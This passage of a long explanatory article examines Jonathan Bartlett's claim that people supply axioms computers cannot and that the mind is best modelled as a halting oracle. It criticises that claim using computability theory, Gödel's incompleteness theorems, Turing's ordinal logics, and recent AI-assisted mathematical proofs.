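# Jonathan Bartlett's argument that computation cannot capture the human mind

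## Who Jonathan Bartlett is, and the ideas the argument starts from

Jonathan Bartlett is an American software engineer and writer who argues that the human mind can do things no computer program can. Bartlett thinks people supply axioms, the starting assumptions of a line of reasoning, that no computer can find for itself. Bartlett therefore concludes that the mind is better modelled as an "oracle", an imaginary device that solves problems no program can, and that artificial intelligence (AI) will not match the mind. The argument draws on a dispute in the philosophy of science over whether scientists may appeal to causes outside nature, and on theorems from the 1930s about the limits of computation and proof.

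Bartlett's programming books include *Programming from the Ground Up*, which uses assembly language to teach beginners, and *Cloud Native Applications with Docker and Kubernetes*. He has a master's degree in theological studies and is research and education director of the Blyth Institute in Broken Arrow, Oklahoma. The institute publishes books and runs conferences on science, engineering and philosophy.

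Bartlett is also a fellow of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. The center is a program of the Discovery Institute, a non-profit think tank in Seattle best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that a designing mind best explains some features of living things. The center sponsors the site Mind Matters News, which has published a headline describing the center as defending "the Irreplaceable Human" and another article stating that "AI will never become conscious." These are the site's words, not Bartlett's. In 2020 Bartlett appeared on the center's podcasts with the engineer Robert J. Marks and the computer scientist Eric Holloway, and Mind Matters News billed them as the "Bradley Center Brain Trust".

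Many of Bartlett's essays for Mind Matters News cover topics that have little to do with the mind, including bank failures, copyright, self-driving cars and the design of large web services. As of March 2026, the newest essay on the site's author page, *Jonathan Bartlett*, was about election polls, and the one before it was about the CrowdStrike software failure of July 2024. Bartlett seems to have written nothing for the site since about the end of 2024.

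### The case against methodological naturalism

Methodological naturalism is the rule that scientific explanations may appeal only to natural causes. The rule applies to scientists' methods, not to their beliefs about what exists, so a physicist who believes in God can follow it at work. Halvorson (2014), in *Why methodological naturalism?*, argues that the rule neither depends on nor supports the claim that nature is all there is. Most scientists never discuss the rule, but it became a public issue through American court cases over creationism and intelligent design in schools. The most important was *Kitzmiller v. Dover* in 2005, where the judge held that science is by definition limited to natural explanations.

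The Blyth Institute held an online conference against the rule on 16 April 2016. McEwan wrote in *Discounted Online Conference*, a notice for a Canadian association of Christians in science, that the aim was to explore research methods that do not follow the rule, across many disciplines. The keynote speaker, Sam Rakover, spoke on explanation in psychology, as the institute announced in a press release, *Internation Online Conference Preview Set for April 4th* (2016). Bartlett and Holloway edited the proceedings, *Naturalism and Its Alternatives in Scientific Methodologies* (Blyth Institute Press, 2017), which range from what counts as science to uses of non-naturalistic methods in particular fields.

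Bartlett's own chapter in that volume is "Philosophical Shortcomings of Methodological Naturalism and the Path Forward", which also appeared in Polish as *Filozoficzne wady naturalizmu metodologicznego i perspektywy na przyszłość* (Bartlett, 2017). The Polish version notes that supporters of methodological naturalism define the rule in many ways, and singles out the strict version, which bars non-natural explanations before anyone has looked at the evidence. Its model is a statement from the National Science Teachers Association, which the National Academy of Sciences repeated in 1998. The statement says that science explains the natural world through natural processes, so "it cannot use supernatural causation in its explanations".

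Bartlett objects to the ban but not to the habit. Someone who would rather study tree frogs than velociraptors doesn't have to give a reason, but needs a very good one to stop others from publishing on velociraptors. Bartlett also thinks the ban does the most damage in fields such as cosmology and evolutionary theory, where researchers try to describe the whole history of their subject. If a cause of the forbidden kind was at work in that history, researchers who follow the ban will get the history wrong.

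Bartlett finds three sources for this ban and attacks each. The first is mechanical philosophy, the idea that nature is a kind of machine. In the seventeenth century this meant passive particles that affect each other only by contact. Newton's gravity did not fit this picture, because it acts at a distance and belongs to matter as an inner power, and Leibniz complained that it was supernatural. Nineteenth-century thinkers rebuilt the idea around fixed laws and determinism, which quantum mechanics then challenged. Present-day philosophers require only that a mechanism have structured parts that act on one another, a test so loose, Bartlett remarks, that a researcher of ghosts could pass it. He concludes that "natural" means whatever the current age finds respectable.

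Newton is the chapter's best example, but it also helps the other side. His law of gravity was exact and anyone could check it against the planets, which is what defenders of the rule want from an explanation. Bartlett's claim that experiments in quantum mechanics have refuted determinism is weaker, because David Bohm's version of the theory is deterministic and predicts the same results. A word can also be useful without a sharp boundary. Donahue (2024), in *Methodological Naturalism, Analyzed*, points out that nobody has a watertight definition of knowledge or causation, and that clear cases (atoms and polar bears on one side, angels and ghosts on the other) are enough to argue with.

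Bartlett's second source is positivism, the doctrine that a statement has meaning only if it can be tested by observation or proved mathematically. The doctrine is meaningless by its own standard, because it cannot be tested or proved in either way. Bartlett adds that Gödel showed no fixed set of axioms yields every mathematical truth. But most philosophers gave up positivism long before 2017, and one can keep the rule without being a positivist.

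The third source is a theological doctrine, which Bartlett dates to the nineteenth century, that people can know nothing about God. Bartlett sees it in a passage that Darwin added to the sixth edition of *On the Origin of Species*, and in Forrest's *Methodological Naturalism and Philosophical Naturalism* (2000). Forrest warned that scientists who admit supernatural explanations must accept that anything logically possible may happen, whatever the laws of nature. Bartlett replies that this follows only if God's actions are beyond understanding, and that if those actions have some intelligible order, scientists can study them like anything else.

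Bartlett proposes replacing the rule with a variety of "methodological frameworks". Each framework limits what researchers study and gives them a system for justifying claims about it. Methodological naturalism would be one framework among several, confined to things that behave mechanically. Bartlett grants that it has served science well by keeping inquiries small and giving researchers a common standard. Other subjects would get their own frameworks, and researchers would also need a way to join the results. Bartlett offers Rakover's work in psychology as a first step. The proposal is more a plan for a method than a method, and it leaves open how to tell a good framework from a bad one.

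### The record of supernatural explanations

*How not to attack Intelligent Design Creationism*, by the philosophers Boudry, Blancke and Braeckman, gives the rule a better defence than the one Bartlett attacks. They think intelligent design has no scientific merit, but they agree with Bartlett that scientists should not exclude the supernatural by definition. Researchers have, for example, run a controlled trial of whether prayer helps heart-bypass patients. It found no effect, but it could have. If it had, and further trials had shown that only prayers approved by the Catholic Church worked, that would have been a revolution, but the rest of science would have continued.

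They defend the rule by arguing that supernatural explanations have been tried and have failed. They compare it to the 1775 decision by the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris to stop considering designs for perpetual-motion machines. The academy had no proof that such a machine was impossible, but it had seen a great many that did not work. On this view, strong enough evidence could overturn the rule.

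McDonald and Tro, who write as Christians, reach much the same position in *In Defense of Methodological Naturalism*. They add that it was often believers who moved science towards natural explanations, because those explanations worked. Donahue reviews the standard examples of this shift. Newton credited God with setting the planets moving in the same plane and direction, but Laplace later derived the pattern from a natural theory of how the solar system formed. Biologists gave up the idea of a vital force that separated living matter from dead. Geologists tried to reconcile the rocks with Noah's flood and failed. Darwin explained species by natural selection instead of a designer.

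Donahue shows that some supernatural hypotheses can be tested, although defenders often add that none can. For example, geologists can check the claim that God made the Earth a few thousand years ago. Donahue prefers to require what the philosopher Robin Collins calls tractability, which means that other branches of science can examine the causes an explanation names. Scientists can trace a child's knocking a glass off a table back through muscles and neurons, but they have nothing comparable to trace when God parts the Red Sea. An explanation that names an immaterial mind acting on a brain would have to meet the same requirement, and this seems a more serious problem for Bartlett than any definition of science.

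Bartlett has no direct answer to the record of failure. At the start of the chapter, Bartlett sets aside the milder view that non-natural explanations are allowed but unfruitful, arguing that what people currently find helpful tells us little about what exists or what we can know. Bartlett cites Boudry and colleagues for their criticism of Forrest but does not discuss their own defence of the rule. The closest Bartlett comes to a reply is a list of scientists with religious motives. Francesco Redi experimented on insects to show that living things do not arise spontaneously; Gregor Mendel, on Bartlett's reading, wanted to show that variation has fixed limits; and Georges Lemaître, a priest, proposed the Big Bang. Religion may well have prompted their work, but God does not appear in Mendel's ratios or Lemaître's equations, and the explanations all three found were natural.

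Others on Bartlett's side do address methodological naturalism's past success. Larmer (2019), in *The Many Inadequate Justifications of Methodological Naturalism*, denies that this success justifies the rule and calls the rule an "explanatory straitjacket". Mind Matters News (2025) was still making this case in June 2025, when it recommended a chapter by Larmer and asked whether the rule should act as a "philosophical gatekeeper".

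### What this has to do with the mind

If someone found that people solve problems no machine could solve, a scientist who follows the rule would have to keep looking for a natural cause. Without the rule, science could consider a non-material mind as a hypothesis. Dropping the rule only allows Bartlett to propose that hypothesis and provides no evidence for it.

The past success of natural explanations may also be a poorer guide to minds than to planets. Donahue grants that the origin of consciousness is unlike the cases where those explanations have succeeded, so their success is weaker evidence that they will explain consciousness too. Bartlett could use this concession, but his argument is about what people can work out, which is a separate question from why they are conscious.

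In a companion chapter, *Nienaturalistyczne metodologie we współczesnej praktyce* (another Polish translation), Bartlett and Holloway (2016) apply the idea directly to people and claim that some fields already work without the rule. Their main example is the economist Ludwig von Mises, who treated human choices as basic facts that economists cannot reduce to physical events. They also cite the investor Peter Thiel, who says the big profits come from important truths that few others accept. Bartlett and Holloway call these truths new axioms and hold that no naturalistic account can explain how people create them.

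Bartlett and Holloway's examples are weaker than their claim. In the passage they quote, Mises says only that nobody *yet* knows how outside events produce particular thoughts, and he accepts the division between mind and matter until somebody does. Boudry and colleagues take a similarly provisional position, but in the opposite direction. Bartlett and Holloway also point to companies that pay people for small tasks such as labelling pictures or transcribing speech, which they call trivial for a child and too hard for the best supercomputers. Software now does both routinely. The companies' need for human help reflected the limits of software at the time, and it leaves open whether the mind is a mechanism.

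Bartlett needs mathematics to show that no program could *ever* do the job, and the 2017 chapter hints at how he uses it. Bartlett finds that one of the modern meanings of "natural" has a definite structure: a phenomenon is natural if a Turing machine can compute it. The chapter associates this definition with the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram. On that definition, a mind that outdoes every Turing machine is outside nature. A naturalist can reject the definition, because nothing in the rule requires every natural process to be computable. Bartlett also rejects it, as one more prejudice of the age, and refers readers to an earlier paper on oracles.

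### Turing machines, halting and oracles

A Turing machine, described by Alan Turing in 1936, is the standard mathematical model of a computer program with unlimited time and memory. It has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule has the form "in state *q*, on reading symbol *s*, write *s*′, move one square left or right, and go to state *q*′". To add one to a number written as a row of strokes, the machine needs two rules: on a stroke, move right; on a blank, write a stroke and stop. No known programming language can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. A question is *computable* if some Turing machine always finishes with the right answer to it.

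Some questions are not computable. The most famous is the halting problem, the problem of deciding, for every program, whether it eventually stops. The answer is often obvious. A program that counts down from ten stops, and one that keeps adding one to a number does not. It is harder to tell for a program that goes through the even numbers above 2, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. That program halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so a general method for deciding halting would settle the conjecture, and many others, without any number theory.

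No Turing machine can do it, and the proof is short. Suppose there were a program *H* that takes any program *P* and any input *x*, always finishes, and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever" for *P* running on *x*. Then a programmer could use *H* to build another program, *D*, which takes a program *P* as its input and does the following:

1. It runs *H* to find out whether *P* halts when given its own text as input.
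2. If *H* outputs "halts", *D* goes into an endless loop.
3. If *H* outputs "runs forever", *D* stops.

When *D* is given its own text as input, it loops forever if *H* outputs "halts" for this case, and it stops if *H* outputs "runs forever". *H* is wrong either way, so no such *H* exists.

The proof rules out a single program that is right about all programs. It still allows programs that are right about a great many, and another program may well give the correct answer for *D*. If a program halts, one can find out by running it and waiting, but this method can't show that a program never halts, because however long one has waited, it might stop at the next step. The proof applies only to Turing machines and has no bearing on whether people can do any better.

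Turing then asked what a machine could compute if it had an *oracle*, an imagined device that answers questions no Turing machine can answer in general. A *halting oracle* answers the halting problem. The machine gives it a program and gets the correct answer in one step. Mathematicians don't specify how an oracle works, because they want to know what else would become computable with one. The same proof as before shows that even a machine with a halting oracle cannot decide halting for all machines that have the same oracle.

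### Axioms, theorems and incompleteness

An *axiom* is a statement that a formal system takes as given, and a *theorem* is a statement derived from the axioms by the system's rules. Write S(*x*) for the number after *x*, so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Two of the usual axioms for addition are *x* + 0 = *x* and *x* + S(*y*) = S(*x* + *y*). From these one can derive that 1 + 1 = 2:

S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)).

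The first step uses the second axiom, and the last step uses the first axiom. Neither step takes insight, so a Turing machine that applies every rule to every axiom in turn will eventually produce every theorem of the system.

The logician Kurt Gödel proved his incompleteness theorem in 1931. In the slightly stronger form usually given today, the theorem is that any consistent, mechanically listable set of axioms containing basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. A set of axioms is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its denial, and mechanically listable if a Turing machine could write it out.

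The halting problem shows why. Arithmetic can express statements about programs, including "*P* never halts". Suppose a system of this kind proved every true statement of that form. Then a Turing machine could decide whether any given program *P* halts by running *P* while listing the system's theorems, until either *P* stops or "*P* never halts" appears. (That theorem would have to be true, because if *P* did halt, the system could also prove that by going through the run step by step, and it would be inconsistent.) But no Turing machine can decide halting for every program, so some program runs forever although the system cannot prove it.

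A mathematician can always add the missing truth as a new axiom. But if the larger system is still consistent and listable, Gödel's result applies to it too, and there is another truth it cannot prove. Bartlett begins his argument about people and computers by asking where such new axioms come from. The 2017 chapter already leans towards an answer when it describes Gödel as having found facts that are true, *knowable* and beyond any fixed set of axioms. Gödel's result covers their truth, but the claim that they are knowable needs a further argument. To know that the sentence Gödel constructed is true, one must know that the axioms are consistent, which a consistent system cannot prove about itself.

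## The argument that people supply axioms and computers only derive theorems

In February 2019 Bartlett answered a reader who had asked why Mind Matters remained sceptical about AI after so many advances. The answer, *Why I Doubt That AI Can Match the Human Mind*, sets aside consciousness and emotion and deals only with cognitive ability. Its argument has six premises:

1. Computers only derive theorems. They work out the consequences of what people give them, much faster than people could, but they cannot establish an axiom.
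2. To recognise which programs halt, a computer needs axioms from outside. Programmers can teach it certain traits of programs that stop or run forever, but it cannot find those traits for itself.
3. There is no "super-axiom" from which all the others follow. Researchers may replace axioms A, B and C with deeper ones that yield A, B and C as theorems, but they will never reach a last set.
4. Second-order logic, which allows statements about all *sets* of numbers as well as all numbers, shows the same gap. Computers handle only those parts of it that people have translated into simpler logic.
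5. Computers break down at infinity. Bartlett offers this as a guess.
6. People keep finding new axioms, as the history of science and mathematics shows.

Bartlett concludes that mind and machine differ in kind, so faster computers will not close the gap.

### Dependent and independent axioms

The axioms in these premises are what Bartlett calls *dependent*. The system implies them, although nobody can deduce them from it. "This program never halts" can be one, because the program's rules fix the answer even where the system has no proof of it. *Independent* axioms set the ground rules in the first place, and Bartlett's example is non-Euclidean geometry. Euclid's axioms allow exactly one parallel to a line through a point beside it. Nineteenth-century mathematicians allowed many, and got a different geometry that is just as consistent. (Logicians call a statement independent if the axioms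 neither prove nor refute it, which covers both of Bartlett's kinds.)

Independent axioms give Bartlett's argument little support. Neither version of the parallel axiom is the correct one, so a program can swap axioms and explore the results with little risk beyond producing a dull or contradictory geometry. A dependent axiom, however, is either true or false, and a false one lets the system prove falsehoods.

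Bartlett considers the objection that people may have a fixed stock of axioms and merely get better at expressing them. People would then use up the stock one day, and computers might catch up. Bartlett thinks this would also mean the end of science and mathematics, and sees no sign of that in their history. This reply doesn't work, because even a short list of axioms has infinitely many theorems. Most mathematicians have worked within one list, the ZFC axioms of set theory, since the 1920s, and they have not run out of things to discover. An endless supply of new axioms also wouldn't show that people are more than machines, because a very simple machine can have such a supply too.

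### A machine that adds its own axioms

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Suppose a program lists the theorems of PA and halts if it reaches a contradiction such as 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the program never halts, but by Gödel's result PA cannot prove this. A mathematician can add "PA is consistent" as an axiom, and the enlarged system can then prove that the program runs forever. So far this fits Bartlett's description, because a person supplied a truth that the original system could not prove.

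The enlarged system cannot prove its own consistency either, so the mathematician has to repeat the step. It is always the same step, and a machine can take it:

PA(0) = PA

PA(*n* + 1) = PA(*n*) + "PA(*n*) is consistent"

A short program can print these axioms forever. If Peano arithmetic (PA) is true of the natural numbers, every axiom the program prints is true, and none follows from the ones before it.

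Bartlett could answer that a person wrote the rule, so the machine's axioms are theorems of that rule. That is fair, but it makes "axiom" mean whatever instructions a system runs on. If the brain is a mechanism, everything anyone has thought of is a "theorem" in this sense too, and the argument was meant to settle whether the brain is a mechanism.

Bartlett's account of how AI researchers work is also out of date. He says they identify the axioms a type of problem needs and then let the computer work from them. Asvin G. (2025), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, describes a shift this century from mechanising the execution of intellectual work to mechanising learning itself. A modern system learns most of its working rules from data, and its designers often cannot say what those rules are.

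### Turing's ordinal logics

The sequence of systems can continue past the finite stages. Combining all the finite stages gives a system PA(ω), where ω (omega) is the first number after all the finite ones. PA(ω) cannot prove its own consistency, so adding its consistency as an axiom gives PA(ω + 1), and so on through ω + ω and far beyond. Numbers that continue the count in this way are called ordinals. Turing studied such sequences in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) and called them ordinal logics.

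To reach an infinite stage, a machine needs a *notation* for it, which is a program that lists the stages below. The same stage has many notations, and Turing found that the choice matters a great deal. For any program *P* that in fact never halts, there is a notation for ω + 1 whose system proves that *P* never halts. This looks like a way round incompleteness, but the construction shows the catch:

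1. The notation counts 0, 1, 2 and so on while running *P* on the side.
2. If *P* ever stops, the notation jumps to a stage *later* than the one it is describing. The system then includes an axiom stating its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.
3. The next stage adds the axiom that this system is consistent. It follows that *P* never stops.

The notation describes a real stage only if *P* never stops, so anyone who knows that the notation is good already knows that *P* never stops. No Turing machine can tell all the good notations from the bad ones, a task harder than the halting problem. A machine can add axioms as long as it has a notation to follow, but no mechanical method picks notations that settle every question.

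Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, quotes a letter from about 1940 in which Turing imagines many machines, each allowing different proofs, and says that choosing among them involves intuition. This is close to Bartlett's view. But Turing later argued that machines could also learn new methods, by making mistakes, altering their own instructions and using some randomness. Copeland uses this to picture a mind as equivalent to one Turing machine at each stage of its development, with learning turning it into a different one.

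Gödel saw a difficulty with this kind of account. If the plan by which one machine turns into the next is itself mechanical, a single machine can do the work of the whole series, and incompleteness applies to that machine. If the plan is not mechanical, that needs an explanation. Copeland suggests that Turing might have pointed to randomness. A random sequence is almost certainly uncomputable, but randomness does not help anyone tell true axioms from false ones.

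### Knowing that an axiom is true

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2018), in *Incompleteness ex machina*, discussed a reader's suggestion that a computer could adopt unproved conjectures as axioms, as mathematicians do. Aaronson agreed that it could. The hard part is deciding which conjectures to adopt, and Gödel and Turing showed that no algorithm can do this infallibly, but people are fallible too. Aaronson was about 98% sure that P ≠ NP, the best-known conjecture in computer science. He was 99.99999% sure that e + π is irrational, but lowered this to 99.99% after another reader questioned the figure. The philosopher Gottlob Frege based a system of arithmetic on an axiom about sets that looked safe, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it.

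Consistent axioms can still have false consequences. Aaronson's example is ZFC with the added axiom that ZFC is *in*consistent. If ZFC is consistent, so is this system, but it presumably implies that a certain program halts when that program actually runs forever. A good axiom must have only true consequences for arithmetic, and neither people nor machines have a general test for that.

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose tried to show that people have an advantage over machines. Suppose that a machine *T* proves exactly the arithmetical statements that a human mathematician can prove. Gödel's method yields a sentence that *T* cannot prove if *T* is consistent. They argued that the mathematician can see that this sentence is true, and so can do something *T* cannot. Bartlett's essay does not mention Lucas or Penrose, but it needs something like their argument to get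 from "no machine has all the axioms" to "people are not machines".

The usual objection is that the mathematician knows only that the sentence is true *if* *T* is consistent, and *T* can prove this conditional too. To know that the sentence is true, the mathematician would have to know that *T*, which is assumed to describe all human mathematical reasoning, is consistent.

Lucas replied that anyone who offers a machine as a model of the mind has to vouch for its consistency, because an inconsistent machine would prove every statement and people don't believe every statement. He regarded people's contradictions as slips that they correct when they notice them. But a program can also withdraw a claim when it finds a contradiction. As Copeland notes, Turing stated the mathematical limit only for machines that must never give a wrong answer, so it doesn't apply to a program that makes mistakes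 and corrects them.

Penrose's more careful answer was that mathematicians do not use an algorithm they could *know* to be sound. He argued that it was implausible that they use a sound one without being able to know it. He also tried to derive a contradiction from the supposition alone that mathematicians are some system *F*. Since they trust their own reasoning, they would trust *F*, and could then see that a certain Gödel sentence is true, though *F* could not prove it even with that supposition added as an axiom. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from assuming that people can be certain their own reasoning is sound, so this is the assumption to give up.

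Gödel thought his theorems allowed for a machine equal to human mathematical intuition, although nobody could prove that it was equal. To rule out such a machine, he added the premise that the human mind could eventually answer every question about numbers. Bartlett's claim that people keep finding axioms is much weaker, because people could keep finding them forever and still miss some.

Penrose's argument also raises a problem for modelling the mind as an oracle, as Bartlett does. Penrose admitted that the argument works almost unchanged against a machine with a halting oracle, and then against machines with stronger oracles. Copeland points out that whichever of these classes of machine Penrose assigns the mind to, the argument would rule that class out. Penrose replied that people need not be able to solve every case of the halting problem, but Copeland thinks this abandons the optimism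 about human abilities on which the argument depends. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, notes that no argument for uncomputable cognition has been as generally accepted as the proof that the halting problem is uncomputable.

### Second-order logic and infinity

Bartlett's appeal to second-order logic has a sound basis. The second-order versions of Peano's axioms describe the whole numbers completely, so every truth of arithmetic follows from them, in the sense that the axioms could not hold if that truth were false. But no mechanical set of rules can derive all these truths. This gives a precise meaning to Bartlett's remark that a system can imply things that nobody can deduce from it.

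The argument doesn't show that people can recognise second-order logical truths that formal rules cannot derive. The continuum hypothesis, which Georg Cantor proposed in 1878, states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. One sentence of second-order logic is a logical truth exactly when this hypothesis is true, so if people could simply recognise such truths, they would know whether the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians still disagree about that, and even about whether the question has an answer.

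Bartlett also challenges readers to imagine how a program could establish the well-ordering of the natural numbers without using any other second-order operation. Well-ordering means that every non-empty set of natural numbers has a least member. In the usual proof, we suppose that a set *A* of natural numbers has no least member. Then 0 is not in *A*, because it would be the least. If none of the numbers from 0 to *n* is in *A*, then *n* + 1 is not in *A* either, because *n* + 1 would be the least. So *A* is empty.

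The last step uses induction, the principle that if something holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for all numbers. When applied to every set of numbers, induction is itself a second-order principle and, given the other axioms, is equivalent to well-ordering. People therefore fail Bartlett's challenge too, and a computer that has induction can carry out the same proof. This leaves open how people came to accept induction, but they might have generalised from finite examples, which a program can also do.

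Bartlett links the halting problem to programs with infinitely many states, which is only roughly right. A program that switches a light on and off forever has two states, and one that keeps adding one to a number has infinitely many but obviously never stops. The theorem does need unlimited memory, because a machine with a fixed amount must eventually stop or repeat itself, but brains don't have unlimited memory either. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands are sympathetic to the idea that some cognition is not algorithmic, yet they say in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (2026) that nobody has proved undecidability in physical nature, mainly because every known case relies on some form of infinity. Besides, a finite proof can settle a question about infinitely many things, and computers can find such proofs.

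### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most striking example is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the infinitely many points where a function called the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line. This implies a very accurate estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to a given size.

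In August, Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that its AI model Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a long-standing result on how many of the zeros satisfy it. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Axios, in *AI is changing math* (2026), that this work went beyond solving problems that people had "fed into it". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude.

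Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified "toy" setting, and guided the work to a corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example starts from an older argument by Stepanov, which settles a similar problem for a different kind of number system. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times that something vanishes at the same point. Multiplicity is hard to find among the whole numbers, so the new proof imitates it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested using √*X* steps for a sum of length *X*, which Alpöge expected to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

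The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's files proved that statement. Dozens of people compiled the files without errors, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, including a form of the axiom of choice. A rewritten version of about 76,000 lines passed the same kinds of checks a few days later.

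Bartlett can accept all this. Claude and Alpöge started from axioms that people had chosen long before, and they produced a theorem. The premise that computers only derive theorems survives, but it now rules out much less of what computers might do. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that such a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In 2018 Aaronson said that nobody knew whether the standard axioms could settle the hypothesis, and one of his readers guessed that they might not. The proof shows that they can, and an AI supplied some of its key ideas. If "deriving theorems" includes work like this, it includes most of what people admire in mathematicians.

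Few mathematicians spend their time looking for new foundations. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) quotes Minhyong Kim as saying, "The practicing mathematician hardly ever worries about Gödel."

### Definitions, conjectures and axioms from machines

Computers have also proposed their own mathematics for decades. *Generative Logic* (2025) describes an early program that defined the prime numbers for itself and used examples to arrive at Goldbach's conjecture, which people had reached in the eighteenth century. A recent system, Minimo, starts from axioms such as Peano's, and one part proposes conjectures for another to prove. The agent in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) starts with only the rules of a simple logic, without human proofs or problems, and uses the theorems it discovers to prove new ones.

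The main difficulty for programs is judging which definitions and conjectures are interesting. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) notes that most possible ones lead to trivial or dull mathematics, and presents a framework in which programs can learn to make this judgment. The difficulty is a real weakness, but it is different from being unable to go beyond a given set of axioms. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) takes the success of trained theorem-provers as a sign that part of what Turing called intuition can be learned, and leaves open whether all of it can.

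Some programs have worked on axioms directly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) cites OTTER, a theorem-prover that found new single axioms from which whole algebraic theories follow. In his essay, Bartlett credits people with this kind of advance, in which a deeper axiom turns the old ones into theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by its AI, that the axiom of choice does not follow from the Partition Principle, which states that dividing a set into parts never yields more parts than the set has members. The axiom of choice implies the principle, and mathematicians had wondered for over a century whether the two were equivalent. Karagila, a set theorist with a long-standing interest in the question, complained in *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics* (2026) that the paper was too badly written to follow.

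None of these programs has produced a new basic axiom that mathematicians adopted for mathematics as a whole, but people rarely do so either. Set theorists have argued for decades over axioms stating that extremely large infinite sets exist. They cannot prove these axioms from ZFC, so they judge them by their consequences and their fit with the rest of mathematics. Gödel's and Turing's theorems do not prevent a program from weighing the same evidence.

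## The proposal to model the mind as a Turing oracle

In a 2019 essay for Mind Matters, Bartlett writes that "a human grasp of infinity" lets people introduce new axioms when a problem needs them. He refers readers to his paper "Using Turing Oracles in Cognitive Models of Problem-Solving", a chapter of *Engineering and the Ultimate* (Bartlett, Halsmer and Hall, 2014), for the details. Eric Holloway summarised and defended the proposal in *Human intelligence as a halting oracle* (Mind Matters, 2018). Holloway is a close colleague of Bartlett's. When the Blyth Institute started a journal in 2018, Holloway was managing editor and Bartlett was associate editor (*The Human Mind from a Computer Science Perspective*, Mind Matters, 2018). This account of the model is based on Bartlett's essay and Holloway's summary.

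The proposal is to describe a person solving a problem as a Turing machine with a halting oracle attached. In outline it works like this:

1. The computational part derives consequences from the axioms it already has, as any program would.
2. It reaches a question that it cannot settle in this way, such as whether some search will ever end.
3. The oracle supplies what is missing. For Holloway this is a verdict, "halts" or "runs forever". Bartlett's essay has people supplying an axiom, such as a trait that marks out programs that never stop.
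4. The computational part adds the new information to its stock and carries on.

A program might start at 1, keep adding 2, and stop if it ever reaches an even number. Running it can't show that it will never stop. But a person who notices that an odd number plus 2 is odd can add the fact that the number is always odd, which implies that the program runs forever. On Bartlett's account, the person supplies this fact as an axiom, and the conclusion can then be calculated from it.

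A psychologist needs to know more about an oracle than a mathematician does, because people make mistakes and can take years to solve hard problems. Neither Bartlett's essay nor Holloway's summary specifies which questions the human oracle can answer, how long it takes or when it fails. Whether someone solves a problem or not, one can say afterwards that the oracle did or didn't answer. As it stands, the model therefore predicts very little that an experimenter could check.

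### Partial halting oracles

An obvious objection is that people cannot decide halting for every program. For example, nobody can tell whether a program will stop if it stops only when it finds a counterexample to some unsolved conjecture. Holloway answers that people may be *partial* halting oracles, which decide halting for fewer programs than a full oracle but for more than any Turing machine can.

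Holloway argues that the idea is coherent by starting with the set of problems a full halting oracle can solve, which is infinite and undecidable. Removing one problem leaves the set infinite and undecidable, and even removing infinitely many can still leave an undecidable set.

He is right that such oracles are mathematically possible, but this argument doesn't prove it. Removing one answer from an oracle doesn't weaken it, because a programmer can write the missing answer into the machine. In the 1950s, Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently proved that such oracles exist by constructing problems that no Turing machine can solve, but whose answers would not be enough to solve the halting problem.

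Removing infinitely many cases from the halting problem can also leave a set that a computer handles easily. If we remove every program that contains a loop or calls itself, infinitely many programs remain, and they all halt. A person who could judge only these would be judging infinitely many cases, but a simple program could do the same. So Holloway has shown that human failures are compatible with people being partial oracles, but the failures are just as compatible with people being ordinary computers. He needs some evidence that the cases people can decide form an undecidable set.

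To find such evidence, Holloway suggests a thought experiment about inventing the next hit piece of software, which he calls "Facegramizon". A lazy inventor describes the desired result to a computer, which tries all possible programs until one produces it. Many of the programs never halt, so the computer cannot run them one after another. It can interleave them, running the first program for a step, then the first two for a step each, and so on, but this is very slow. An oracle could rule out all the programs that never halt, and a partial oracle could rule out some of them. Holloway concludes that an oracle would make a visible difference to a search, so one could detect it by inference to the best explanation, accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence.

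Some programs that halt run for an extremely long time first, so the computer would still have to interleave the remaining programs, and the speed-up would depend on how many the oracle had removed. A full oracle could do much better if the inventor altered each program to halt only when it produced the wanted result, then asked the oracle whether the altered program halts.

The larger problem is that software developers don't search blindly through all possible programs. They reuse parts they know work, and they test and repair as they go. Any sensible method, including those that AI coding tools use, beats a blind search, so the fact that developers beat it is not evidence that their minds work as oracles.

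### The exchange with Swamidass

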